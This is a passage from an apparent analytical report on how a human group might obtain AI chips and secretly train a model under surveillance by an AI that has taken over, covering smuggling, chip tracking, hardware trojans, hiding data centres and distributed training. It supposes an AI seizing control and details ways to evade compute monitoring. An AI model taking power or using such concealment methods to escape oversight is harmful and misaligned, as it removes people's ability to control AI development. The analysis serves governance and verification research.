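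Smuggling is also lucrative, since smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times their original price. CNAS found 132 listings for restricted chips in a partial search of three Chinese online marketplaces, and many sellers posted photographs of their stock. Some of the people best placed to stop the trade seem to have joined it. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over the sale of 130 advanced servers and described a senior Nvidia manager as the central figure, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026).

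Enforcement was poorly funded. CNAS calculated that smugglers had probably made $140 million from three reported deals, while the US agency responsible for export controls had $55 million a year for enforcement. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that the rules have gaps, including resale through third countries. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes prosecutions involving apparently legitimate companies, transit through Southeast Asia and relabelled goods. In another case, an order for 2,400 H100s was large enough to require a visit from Nvidia staff, but they came to check that the equipment had been properly installed.

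If the incumbent ruled the whole world, the group would have nowhere safe to send smuggled chips. Much of the chip smuggling into China was discovered only afterwards. Epoch AI observes that smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept, since catching a repeat offender exposes earlier deals. Late discovery hardly mattered to a Chinese buyer, because the chips were already out of investigators' reach. But the arrest of the group's supplier, even a year after delivery, could lead the incumbent to the chips while a training run was under way.

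The enforcement budget would stop being a constraint as well, since an incumbent could compare every invoice with every delivery.

The market's survival would depend on what the incumbent allowed. If companies could still buy AI chips for approved purposes, some chips might be diverted from legitimate sales, and warehouse workers could still be persuaded to help. If the incumbent stopped selling AI chips to humans, any attempt to buy one would expose the buyer. The 3 percent that reached China is a poor guide to what the group could obtain, because those buyers had a powerful state on their side and the police were understaffed.

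### Tracking chips after they leave the factory

Governments and manufacturers have begun to close some of the gaps. Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought were at risk of diversion. These trackers can expose a whole smuggling route, but someone has to suspect the shipment first. An incumbent AI that ran the warehouses could avoid this limit by putting a tracker in every crate.

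Location verification is meant to keep working after a chip is delivered. CNAS proposed that chip designers add software that would let an owner prove a chip was not in China. In the simplest version, the chip exchanges messages with a server at a known location, and the server measures how long each reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. This is precise enough to tell one large region from another, but not to find a building.

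At the start of December 2026, no US law required exporters to check whether their chips had been diverted. The Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025, would require them to do so. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements and location signals from the chips as possible methods. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version a House committee passed in March gives the government up to a year to impose the requirement, applies to chips sent abroad, and mentions only periodic inspections, not surprise ones. Rehman has no legal training but quotes the bill directly.

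The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia among others, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, recalled the private reaction of Nvidia's own representatives as "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing. In November, Congress was considering this bill and two others on chip security for the annual defence act. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that by 3 December the leaders of both chambers had agreed to attach three chip-export bills, presumably the same ones.

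Nvidia already has a tool that could show which country its chips are in. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) describes the tool, Fleet Intelligence, announced in December 2025, which lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. Nvidia would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. Dille's *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (2026) reports that the company also announced wider export-control programmes on 30 November 2026.

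These systems all rely on chips being connected to a network. A checking server can't locate a disconnected chip, but it can detect which chip has stopped responding. Today that might mean a fault, a sale or a warehouse without internet access, and there are far too many such cases for officials to follow up. An incumbent with intrusive powers could require every chip to report regularly and visit the last known owner of any that didn't. Chips sold before such a system existed would be harder to deal with, because they would never have reported.

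### Why new chips could not be trusted

Even if the group diverted some new chips, an incumbent that ran the factory could have altered them before they left. It could have added the security features that Baker and colleagues propose for treaties, or features more harmful to the group. An altered chip might record what it had computed, stop working when it received a certain signal, or produce slightly wrong results in rare circumstances.

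Such changes can be very hard to find. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, and a harmful change might involve only a handful. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker et al., 2013) showed how a manufacturer could weaken a random-number generator by changing the chemical treatment of a few transistors but not their shape or wiring. The result would look normal under an optical microscope and pass the usual tests.

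Better microscopes make tampering easier to find. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) compared electron-microscope images of four chips with the original design files and found 37 of 40 deliberate changes. The three missed changes were all on the chip with the smallest features, and AI chips have much smaller features still. The method also destroys the chip it examines, so the group could test only a sample, which might not include the chips the manufacturer had altered. The group would also need Nvidia's confidential design files for comparison, and the incumbent could have changed those too.

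The group could also test the chips by repeating part of each calculation on older hardware and comparing the answers. This would catch frequent errors but probably not a fault that appeared only under conditions the incumbent had chosen. Keeping the chips off every network would stop them from sending reports but not from producing wrong answers. Wrong answers are a particular concern for a group trying to build an AI it can trust, because it already has no reliable way to check what a training run has produced.

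An incumbent may be able to tamper with a chip without altering its silicon. Every AI chip runs firmware, low-level software that the manufacturer supplies and signs, and a malicious update could compromise a chip that was sound when it was sold.

All this applies mainly to embedded surveillance. If humans still ran the factories and the incumbent could only watch them, new chips would be about as trustworthy as they are now.

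### Chips made before the takeover

Older chips avoid most of these problems, as long as the incumbent did not help design them and nobody installs its updates. Epoch AI estimates that an AI chip typically lasts three to six years. The world's stock tripled in 2025, so about two thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of the year. A group that started soon after a takeover would have several years before the chips' age became a serious problem.

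The group could not use most of these chips. Seven companies own more than three quarters of the stock and keep it largely in big data centres, which the incumbent would want for itself and would presumably secure first. The group would have to look to smaller cloud companies, universities and businesses. Sixteen H100s fill just two servers, and a great many organisations own that many. But their purchases are on record, and C4ADS found university contracts for a few dozen chips even though the suppliers had bundled them into much larger orders. An owner under remote surveillance might plausibly report that two servers had broken down and been scrapped, but under intrusive surveillance the incumbent could ask to see them. Chips that someone had quietly set aside before the takeover would be safer under either kind of surveillance.

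Chips from earlier generations are slower but still useful. Epoch AI counts 400 of Nvidia's A100s, first sold in 2020, as 126 H100-equivalents, so about three A100s match one H100 but use nearly twice the electricity. The oldest AI chips largely fall outside Epoch AI's ownership figures, which start in 2022. Demand has been so strong that Epoch AI assumes CoreWeave will retire none of its older chips in 2026, so the group would have to get them from owners who were still using them.

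Consumer graphics cards are by far the hardest chips to account for. Manufacturers ship tens of millions of them a year, people buy them in shops to play games, and Epoch AI's count leaves them out. Most are too weak to be of much use, but one of the best, Nvidia's RTX 4090, released in 2022, has 24 gigabytes of memory and about a sixth of an H100's speed at 16-bit training. A single card can run a small model, and about 42 could hold one with a trillion weights, although they would run it slowly because they lack the fast links that connect data-centre chips.

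Even these cards would be less anonymous under embedded surveillance. Most need driver software that the incumbent would supply, and any card that had been online could have reported its existence. An incumbent with weaker powers would struggle to find a few dozen cards among millions.

To match 4,000 H100s for training, the group would need about 24,000 RTX 4090s. These would draw about 11 megawatts before cooling, nearly four times as much as the H100s. They would also lose much of their speed waiting for data from one another. Running that many cards together would attract attention, even if buying them one at a time might not.

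## Hiding one large training facility

Once the group has its chips, it could use them most easily in a single building, because chips in a training run constantly exchange data, which takes longer over greater distances. A two-year run would use 400 to 40,000 H100s, drawing 0.6 to 64 megawatts including cooling. How much an outsider could notice depends mostly on the facility's size. Koopmanschap and Barten compared facilities of three sizes, assuming about 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent before cooling.

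| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment outside | Where else the same equipment stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly on much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or a concrete pad | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | 43 percent of US commercial buildings |

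### Waste heat and cooling equipment

Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat. Ten thousand H100-equivalents fit in about 2,000 square metres, so each square metre of floor produces around 5 kilowatts of heat, five times the power of strong midday sunlight. A roof can't shed that much heat by itself, so the building needs machinery to carry it outside.

Large sites often use cooling towers, which remove heat by evaporating water. Evaporating a kilogram of water takes about 2.4 megajoules, so a 10-megawatt site that relied on towers would lose roughly 360 tonnes a day. Towers only make economic sense above 5 to 10 megawatts. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have one, compared with only 3 percent of smaller buildings. A row of towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building would therefore look unusual in satellite images. A site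 with 1,000 H100-equivalents doesn't need towers, so it could not be identified this way.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study by a trained imagery analyst, found that most of the equipment that identifies a data centre is visible in images where each pixel covers 50 centimetres or less. Seeing the small fans on air-cooled chillers requires about 30 centimetres. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a model that also estimates a site's power from the number and size of the cooling fans in such images. For a Google site in Omaha with seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, the model gave 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. The method fails if the analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch AI once mistook the condensers on a Microsoft building in Wisconsin for cooling towers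 and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

Some large data centres have little visible cooling equipment. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious outdoor fans, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as newer chips use more power per rack, but a group using older chips wouldn't have that problem. The 10-megawatt threshold therefore applies to typical buildings, and a large facility can be an exception.

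A thermal camera avoids some of this by recording the infrared radiation from warm surfaces. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a drone survey of a 50-megawatt unit with a reported start date of October 2025. The unit's rooftop coolers were uniformly cold, so it was not yet running. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* promises to detect from orbit when a data centre starts running. Both companies sell this kind of monitoring. SatVu's newest satellite, launched in March 2026, has a resolution of 3.5 metres, so a 12-metre container would cover only a few pixels. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests looking for a steady temperature, since a data centre's chips run all day and may keep it within a narrow range. However, a bakery or cold store may also be warm at night. The Federation of American Scientists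 still lists thermal images of working data centres as a subject for future research.

### Clymer's satellite classifier

The 10-megawatt threshold rests largely on a single test. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a program that identifies data centres in satellite images, along with a test of it on facilities of known capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the program recognised every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts). The notes on the smallest describe it as a small university cluster.

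Four misses are weak evidence, because a program that recognised half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about one time in sixteen. The sample also contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program's limit could lie anywhere in that range. A project with 4,000 H100s, at 6.4 megawatts, would fall within it.

A perfect score on large data centres also doesn't show how often the program would mistake a factory for one, which matters a lot with millions of buildings to check. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude only that the test proves detection is possible at 10 megawatts, though a more determined searcher might find smaller sites.

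### Construction and deliveries

A new building is easiest to spot while it is going up. The Federation of American Scientists followed the construction of a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, through satellite images from May 2024 to November 2025. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, in which each pixel covers 10 metres, were enough to show the disturbed ground and the outline of the site. In April 2025 the builder announced that the steel structures were complete, but a sharper image from earlier that month showed that workers had not even finished the foundations. Images taken before the roof goes on can also reveal how many rows of racks a hall will hold.

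Satellite operators keep old images, so the incumbent could look up any building's history, including the years before it took power. A hall that the group had built in advance would still appear in the archived images.

Moving into an existing building avoids most of this. Parshall estimates that 20,000 chips need at least 4,000 square metres, plus more than 1,000 for cooling, which would fit in a medium-sized warehouse. Deliveries would also be hard to notice from above. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so the 500 servers for a 4,000-chip project would fit in a handful of lorries. Purchase records are more of a problem, because the building also needs transformers, chillers and racks. Baker and colleagues note that data centres contain many specialised components besides AI chips, and that their suppliers' records could lead to a hidden site.

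### Electricity supply

A large site needs a substation to step down high-voltage power and often has rows of backup generators, both of which are visible from orbit. Epoch AI uses the combination of these and cooling equipment to distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. They can also reveal the site's capacity. At xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, the Federation of American Scientists compared a new substation with an older one of known capacity and inferred that the new one could supply about 150 megawatts. The local utility's announcements roughly confirmed this estimate.

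A site that draws only a few megawatts doesn't need its own substation. According to Parshall, a typical local distribution line, which normally serves a whole neighbourhood, carries about 6 megawatts. A 4,000-chip site would need about that much, so it would probably need a new connection. A 400-chip site could draw its 0.64 megawatts through a single ground-mounted transformer, the kind of metal box that stands outside many shops and offices.

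A large site's steady demand for power is unusual, but smelters, paper mills and chip factories also run day and night. So do cryptocurrency mines, and US officials have identified 137 of them with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. If the incumbent can get meter readings, it can detect much smaller loads than it could by satellite.

### Noise, vibration and electromagnetic emissions

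The remaining signatures can be detected only from a short distance on land. A transformer hums at 100 or 120 hertz, depending on the country, because its steel core stretches and shrinks slightly twice in every cycle of the mains current. A unit of 1 to 2 megawatts produces around 60 decibels a metre away, about as loud as conversation. Sound spreading freely loses 20 decibels for every tenfold increase in distance, so the hum falls to 40 decibels at 10 metres and 20 at 100, well below the background noise of a town. Fans are louder and can be heard from further away, but the same is true of the fans at any factory.

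Pumps and compressors also shake the ground, which seismic sensors can detect. The changing currents in electronic equipment produce radio waves and magnetic fields. These emissions weaken rapidly with distance, and metal walls block much of the radio part. Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate how small a facility would have to be for any of these signals to disappear. They observe that the sensors have to be near the suspected site, so the sensors are useful for confirming a suspicion but not for searching a country. An incumbent that already controlled the microphones in millions of phones would have sensors close to most buildings, but it would still have to distinguish a data centre's fans from other fans.

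### What open researchers have found

Private researchers have already located nearly half of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI's map covered 15 percent in November 2025, from just 13 American sites, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Its *AI data centers* puts coverage at 44 percent, across 86 sites, in September 2026. By 3 December, coverage had reached 46 percent, with an uncertainty range of 30 to 79 percent.

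Other groups have made similar lists. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 data centres outside the United States. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes a search for American projects that often operate through obscure holding companies, such as Meta's Wildcat LLC.

Most of these sites were not hard to find. Epoch AI usually learns of a site from announcements, news reports, other databases or social media, then uses satellite images to find its exact location and measure it. In one exception, the team was looking for a Meta building in Ohio and came across sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. The sites are also large. The 99 that Epoch AI counted have a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, an average of more than 200 megawatts each, or three times what the largest project considered here would use. Epoch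 AI warns that its data may be missing many sites below 100 megawatts.

The Federation of American Scientists concludes that ordinary satellite images are good for tracking known sites but badly suited to finding unknown ones, partly because they are expensive. Commercial images start at about $15 per square kilometre, so a single set covering the whole United States would cost around $140 million at that price, and clouds would obscure some of it. An incumbent that controlled the satellites wouldn't have to buy images and could photograph the same places repeatedly.

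### Underground

Rock hides an underground building and blocks its infrared radiation, but it doesn't remove the heat. Over two years, a 6.4-megawatt site would release about 4 × 10¹⁴ joules, enough to warm nine million cubic metres of rock by 20 degrees. Heat spreads only about 20 metres through solid rock in that time, so the rock around a compact hall couldn't absorb it all. Air or water has to carry the heat to the surface, where it comes out through vents or cooling equipment that a thermal camera might detect.

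Digging also leaves traces. Intelligence agencies already use seismic and other geophysical methods to look for underground construction, although *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cautions that these may not distinguish a data centre from any other tunnel. Koopmanschap and Barten consider seismic monitoring most useful for buried sites, where cameras fail, but note that damping the vibrations could defeat it. An old mine would need less digging, and a working one already has ventilation, heavy machinery and a large power supply, but any of its miners might reveal the project.

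### Inside an industrial plant

A steel mill or chemical works has its own substations, cooling towers, noise and heat, so it can mask several signs of a data centre at once. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, consider an ordinary industrial building the easiest place to hide a data centre, because deliveries and workers coming and going would surprise nobody.

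Few industrial plants use enough electricity to hide a large training facility. Parshall assumes that a hidden facility becomes noticeable once its power use exceeds a fifth of its host's average. By that rule, a 32-megawatt facility needs a host that averages at least 150 to 160 megawatts, and only about fifty industrial sites in the United States are that large. They include refineries, smelters and chip factories, and they belong to heavily documented industries. A 2,048-chip facility drawing 3.3 megawatts has fewer than a thousand possible hosts, and a 4,000-chip facility would have fewer still.

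About half of the fifty large plants generate their own power, but diverting a fifth of it would still show up in records other than the utility's, because the plant would have to sell less electricity or make less of its product. The one-fifth rule is Parshall's assumption, and a careful accountant might notice a much smaller discrepancy. An incumbent that audited fifty or even a thousand plants could find the facility without sophisticated methods.

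### Off the grid

A site that generates its own electricity has no utility meter, and Koopmanschap and Barten regard on-site generation as a fairly simple way for a facility of any size to evade power monitoring. It may also look normal, because governments have begun to encourage data centres to install their own generators.

Generating the power creates new signatures, however. Diesel generators would burn about 40,000 litres a day to supply 6.4 megawatts, roughly a road tanker every day for two years. They would also give off more heat than the chips, since an engine turns less than half its fuel's energy into electricity. Gas turbines need a pipeline and have exhaust stacks that can be counted in photographs. In April 2025, an aerial photograph of xAI's Memphis site showed 35 turbines, though the company had been offered permits for only 15. After public complaints, xAI began to remove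 the extra ones.

Solar power needs no fuel, but it takes a lot of land. Even in sunny places, panels produce only about a quarter of their rated power on average, so a 6.4-megawatt site would need at least 25 megawatts of panels. These would cover about 50 hectares, and the site would also need batteries for the night. *Global Renewables Watch* (2025) used software to map the world's commercial solar farms and onshore wind turbines from satellite images, with construction dates going back to October 2017. A solar farm wouldn't be suspicious in itself, but one that sold no electricity might be.

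Small nuclear reactors would remove the need for fuel deliveries and large areas of land. American naval reactors each produce between tens of megawatts and the low hundreds, and at least a hundred exist. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* mentions naval reactors as a possible source of covert power for a state, but a group without a navy could hardly get one.

### Underwater

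Teague and colleagues examined in detail the idea of hiding the computers in the sea, and concluded that it would be possible but far harder than the alternatives on land. The water would absorb the heat, and a satellite camera can't see 35 metres down. Baker and colleagues list underwater data centres among the sites that inspectors would struggle to find.

Underwater data centres already exist on a small scale. Microsoft's Project Natick kept 864 servers in a sealed steel cylinder off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020. Fewer than one percent of them failed, about an eighth of the rate on land, probably because the cylinder contained dry nitrogen and had no people inside to jostle the equipment. But the module drew only 240 kilowatts, and Microsoft ended the project in 2024. The Chinese company Highlander runs commercial modules off Hainan.

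A training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 150 to 200 megawatts, about the power of 700 such modules. Teague and colleagues assume larger pods of 2 megawatts each, though no one has been independently shown to operate a pod that powerful underwater. The run would need 75 to 100 of these pods, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed. Cooling them would be manageable, and so would powering them, since existing submarine cables carry much more electricity than this.

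Maintenance is the main obstacle to hiding a large training facility underwater. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, unexpected interruptions stopped the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would be interrupted about every half hour. Many faults in such clusters are in the network, and technicians usually fix them by unplugging and replugging a connector or cleaning dust off an optical fibre. Operators of current underwater pods can't do either without raising the pod. A state could install many spare chips and connections and accept long delays, but most groups could not.

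Once the pods were running, their heat would be hard to detect. The temperature rise of the water flowing over them is roughly

temperature rise = heat released per second / (heat capacity of water per cubic metre × current speed × width of the site × depth of the mixed layer).

A current of just 0.17 metres a second would limit the warming from a 200-megawatt site to 0.3 °C, assuming the site is 100 metres wide and the heat mixes through the top 10 metres of water. Coastal currents are usually faster than that, and sea-surface temperature naturally varies by 0.3 to 0.5 °C even in the steadier parts of the ocean. But a 150-megawatt cluster in a sheltered lake could warm the surface by 0.7 °C, or by as much as 2.4 °C in summer, when the upper water doesn't mix with the colder water below. Quiet inlets are therefore the worst places to run the pods, even though construction would be easiest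 to conceal there.

Sound travels much better in water than in air. Teague and colleagues estimate, with a wide margin of error, that underwater microphones could detect the transformers' hum from about 5 to 20 kilometres away. The US Navy's listening network for submarines would be little help, because it relies on a deep layer of ocean that carries sound for hundreds of kilometres, and the pods would lie in shallow coastal water. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations also hum at the same frequency, so a searcher would have to send an underwater drone to map the seabed with sonar to be sure of what it had heard. An incumbent would not need the permission that human inspectors would need to enter another country's territorial waters, which extend 22 kilometres from the coast.

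An undersea facility would be easiest to catch during construction. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 can lay heavy power cables. Most can be tracked by the position signals that commercial ships transmit, and radar satellites can spot a ship that has switched its transmitter off. Making the pressure vessels would require the kind of shipyard that builds submarines, and those are few and well known. Later maintenance would repeatedly bring ships back to the same spot. For these reasons, Teague and colleagues consider underground sites and disguised industrial buildings more likely choices, even though those may be easier to detect once they are running.

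### The outcome at each level of surveillance

Remote surveillance would almost certainly detect 40,000 chips in one place. Koopmanschap and Barten say deliberate concealment might still hide 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they have in mind a state that can protect the site. A group without that protection would need one of a few dozen giant plants, and the incumbent would know about all of them.

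A 4,000-chip site in an existing industrial building has perhaps about an even chance of escaping notice. It is smaller than anything Clymer's program is known to have recognised, and close in size to the 5,000-chip clusters that a state could probably hide. But an incumbent could do better than one researcher's program by combining clues. It could notice, for example, that a building has as much cooling equipment as a hospital but an almost empty car park, and a two-year training run would give it two years of photographs to check. A 400-chip site would look much like other buildings from above, and purchase records and people would be more likely to expose it.

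Intrusive surveillance removes most of this uncertainty, because the incumbent can send inspectors to any building that looks suspicious in an image. Visiting fewer than a thousand American plants would take about three months at ten a day, and inspectors could find hidden rooms by comparing each building's floor plan with its measured size. A 4,000-chip site would probably be found before it finished a two-year training run. A 400-chip site would have a better chance only because many more buildings could hold it, and that advantage shrinks as the incumbent assigns more inspectors.

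Under embedded surveillance, the incumbent would run the host plant, the power company and the firms that service the chillers. A single large facility could survive only where the incumbent's control had not reached, and it would need its own power supply and equipment from before the takeover. Its fuel deliveries, solar panels or warm exhaust would still be visible from orbit.

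## Splitting the training among many small sites

A building with 4,000 chips is hard to hide mainly because it is large, so the group might spread the chips over many buildings. A site with sixteen H100s, drawing about 26 kilowatts, is far too small to stand out in a satellite image. These small sites, called islands, would train a model jointly. Each island is harder to find than a large facility, but the project has many more places where something can go wrong.

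### How islands train one model together

In an ordinary data centre, all the chips work on the same version of the model. After every training step they combine the weight adjustments each has calculated, and no chip can start the next step until the exchange is complete. This requires links of hundreds of gigabits a second, thousands of times faster than a home internet connection.

DiLoCo (short for distributed low-communication training), a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, needs far less. Each island starts with its own full copy of the model and a separate share of the training data. It trains that copy for a set number of steps, H, without contacting the others. It then works out how far its weights have moved, and the M islands average their changes:

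average change = (1/M) × sum over all islands of (weights before the H steps − weights after them)

Every island applies the average to the version it started from, with a larger change in directions that earlier rounds also moved in. It then begins the next round from the result.

Exchanging once every H steps cuts the traffic by a factor of H. Islands can cut it further by sending only the largest changes and saving the rest for later rounds. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) did both in *Covenant-72B*, training for 30 steps between exchanges and compressing each update by a factor of about 146, which together reduced the traffic more than 4,000-fold. Each round took 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of exchange, so the chips were busy about 94.5 percent of the time.

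Early versions of the method made every island wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), also from Google DeepMind, describes a central program that combines updates as soon as a minimum number of islands have sent them. An island that stops can rejoin later and catch up. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips that each failed about once a year, one tightly linked system did useful work 40 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for sixteen independent groups. A hidden project could therefore continue training after losing an island, although this would help less if the incumbent had found the island.

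### What splitting costs

Memory is the tightest constraint. Each site has to hold the whole model, and training takes much more memory than running because the chips must also store pending adjustments to the weights and records of earlier ones. In simulations Rahman ran for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reported in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), sixteen H100s with 1,280 gigabytes of memory between them can train a model of about 91 billion weights, which works out to 14 bytes per weight. The same chips could run a model with a trillion weights, but adjusting all of those weights would take around 14,000 gigabytes at that rate. Sites this small therefore can't do that kind of further training on the biggest open-weight models.

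Several sites can pool their memory if each holds only some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next. But those results have to cross the internet at every training step, and compressing them enough to fit the connection makes the training less accurate.

Splitting also wastes computing. In Rahman's model, long gaps between exchanges waste 2 to 10 percent of it and compression wastes about 1 percent. Averaging usually wastes far more, between 10 and 85 percent depending on the number of islands and the size of the model. Islands that have learned from different data may arrive at different good solutions, and the average of two good solutions can be worse than either.

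A further loss comes from training a model that is too small. For any amount of computing there is a best model size, and a smaller model gains less and less from extra training. In Rahman's example at the scale of Llama 3.1-405B, a large model that Meta released in 2024, 625 islands with 50 A100 chips each perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations in two years. Splitting the training reduces this to the equivalent of 3.8 × 10²⁵ in one data centre, and using a small model reduces it again to 1.2 × 10²⁵, about 5 percent of the original figure. Rahman considers the second reduction too harsh in mild cases, because developers often choose a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

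### The largest runs so far

Covenant-72B, from March 2026, has 72 billion weights and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. Rahman estimates that the training took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Up to 20 participants took part at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, or about 18 H100-equivalents, so the sites were close in size to a 16-chip island. The model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, compared with 65.6 percent for Llama-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023 and trained on nearly twice as much text.

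*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey from June 2026, lists Covenant-72B as the largest known model from this kind of decentralised pretraining. It also describes how Nvidia trained a 340-billion-weight model across two data centres, but companies can control the network between their own sites.

Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (July 2026) reported in *Agora* on a run with many more sites and a much smaller model. Over 40 days, 330 contributors, most using consumer graphics cards, trained a model with 8.6 billion weights at 63 percent of the efficiency of a conventional H100 cluster. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The model was split into seven parts, and no participant ever held all the weights. This might help a hidden project, since capturing one site would not give away the model. But at the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, the run used only about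 2.6 × 10²² FLOP.

Even Covenant-72B used a twelfth of the computing of Kimi K2.5 and about a two-hundredth of that of a 10²⁶-operation run. Kryś, Sharma and Egan distinguish distributed training, which uses several clusters, from decentralised training, which relies on contributions from a community. The record runs were decentralised, and their organisers recruited contributors in public, so they are evidence that training over the internet works but not that anyone could keep it secret.

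### MIRI's simulation and the registration limit

Scher and colleagues originally based their limit of 16 H100-equivalents per unmonitored site on chip speed alone. Some A100s have as much memory as H100s but are slower, so a site with 50 of these would stay under the limit while having 4,000 gigabytes of memory, enough to train a model with 250 billion weights.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) therefore added a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory. According to the simulation, this nearly doubles an evader's cost and requires five times as many sites. Rahman's full paper, published a month later, also estimates about five times as many sites, but only about 50 percent more cost for a 10²⁵ run.

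An incumbent would have no reason to let people keep 16 chips unregistered, so the group couldn't rely on this threshold. The simulation is still useful because it estimates how the number of sites grows when each one has to stay small. The cheapest arrangements Rahman found under the original speed limit, with a connection of 100 megabits a second at each site, were these:

| Training run | Sites | Chips at each site | Computing left after splitting losses | Hardware cost |
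|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | 16 GH200 | 37% | $31 million |
| GPT-4 (2.1 × 10²⁵) | 101 | 16 GH200 | 26% | $91 million |
| Llama 3.1-405B (3.8 × 10²⁵) | 625 | 50 A100 | 15% | $441 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | 16 H100 | 39% | $3.8 billion |

Ten times as much computing takes about 140 times as many sites. The last row is uncertain, though, because Rahman fitted the efficiency losses to experiments with at most 16 copies of the model and 16 billion weights, then extrapolated to runs with up to 250 times as many copies. Parshall used a modified version of the same simulator, with a milder penalty for averaging and connections ten times as fast, and found that 10²⁶ FLOP needed only 298 sites under both treaty limits. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the two nearly agree on 15 or 16 sites with the faster connections. The number of sites is therefore fairly well established for a small run but uncertain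 by a factor of sixteen for a large one.

### Finding an island by its electricity use

Parshall's paper examines whether the American power grid would expose such islands. A constant load of 26 kilowatts practically rules out putting one in a home. The small transformers that serve American houses are built for 25 to 50 kilowatts, and a house with that load would probably need a second air conditioner running through the winter.

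Commercial buildings are a better hiding place. Parshall used a weighted federal survey of 6,436 buildings to estimate that about 943,000 of the country's 5.9 million commercial buildings average more than 25 kilowatts, so an island's total consumption would look ordinary. The timing would be unusual, however, because an island trains around the clock and most businesses close at night. Their load factor, which is average demand divided by peak demand, is about 0.5, while an island's stays close to 1.

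Of 796 measured buildings averaging at least 50 kilowatts, only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. A government computer model of the national building stock contained almost no such buildings. If the measured share held for all 943,000 buildings, a search for flat demand would flag about 7,000. The true number could be quite different, because most measured buildings belonged to universities and public bodies, and about 116,000 American buildings have a data-centre room. But even several times 7,000 would be manageable, since OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

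About 85 percent of American commercial meters already record demand every hour or every 15 minutes. Anyone who could read the meters could therefore easily find an island on its own meter, which Parshall calls "bare". Running the island only half the time would make its demand look more normal, but the group would need twice as many chips to finish on schedule.

Utilities could also look for islands from further up the line. In recordings from the Caltech campus, switching on a 26-kilowatt load caused a jump seven to eight times the background noise at night, but ordinary equipment could mask it by day. Subtracting the readings of meters further down the line made the jump stand out in daytime too. Parshall also tried to detect the regular rhythm of training steps in the current. This worked in some tests, but one false alarm a day on each of the country's 200,000 local distribution lines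 would add up to six million a month. Nobody has published power measurements of a DiLoCo run, so the evidence for these methods is much weaker than for simply reading the meters.

### Islands behind a larger customer's meter

The search for flat demand fails if the island shares a meter with a much larger customer. A factory's daily rise and fall would largely hide a small constant load. Parshall calls such an island "cloaked" and assumes, as for larger facilities, that it escapes notice if the host uses at least five times as much power. About 235,000 American sites are large enough to hide a 16-chip island. Meter data can't show which of these sites have one, so finding the islands requires inspecting the sites.

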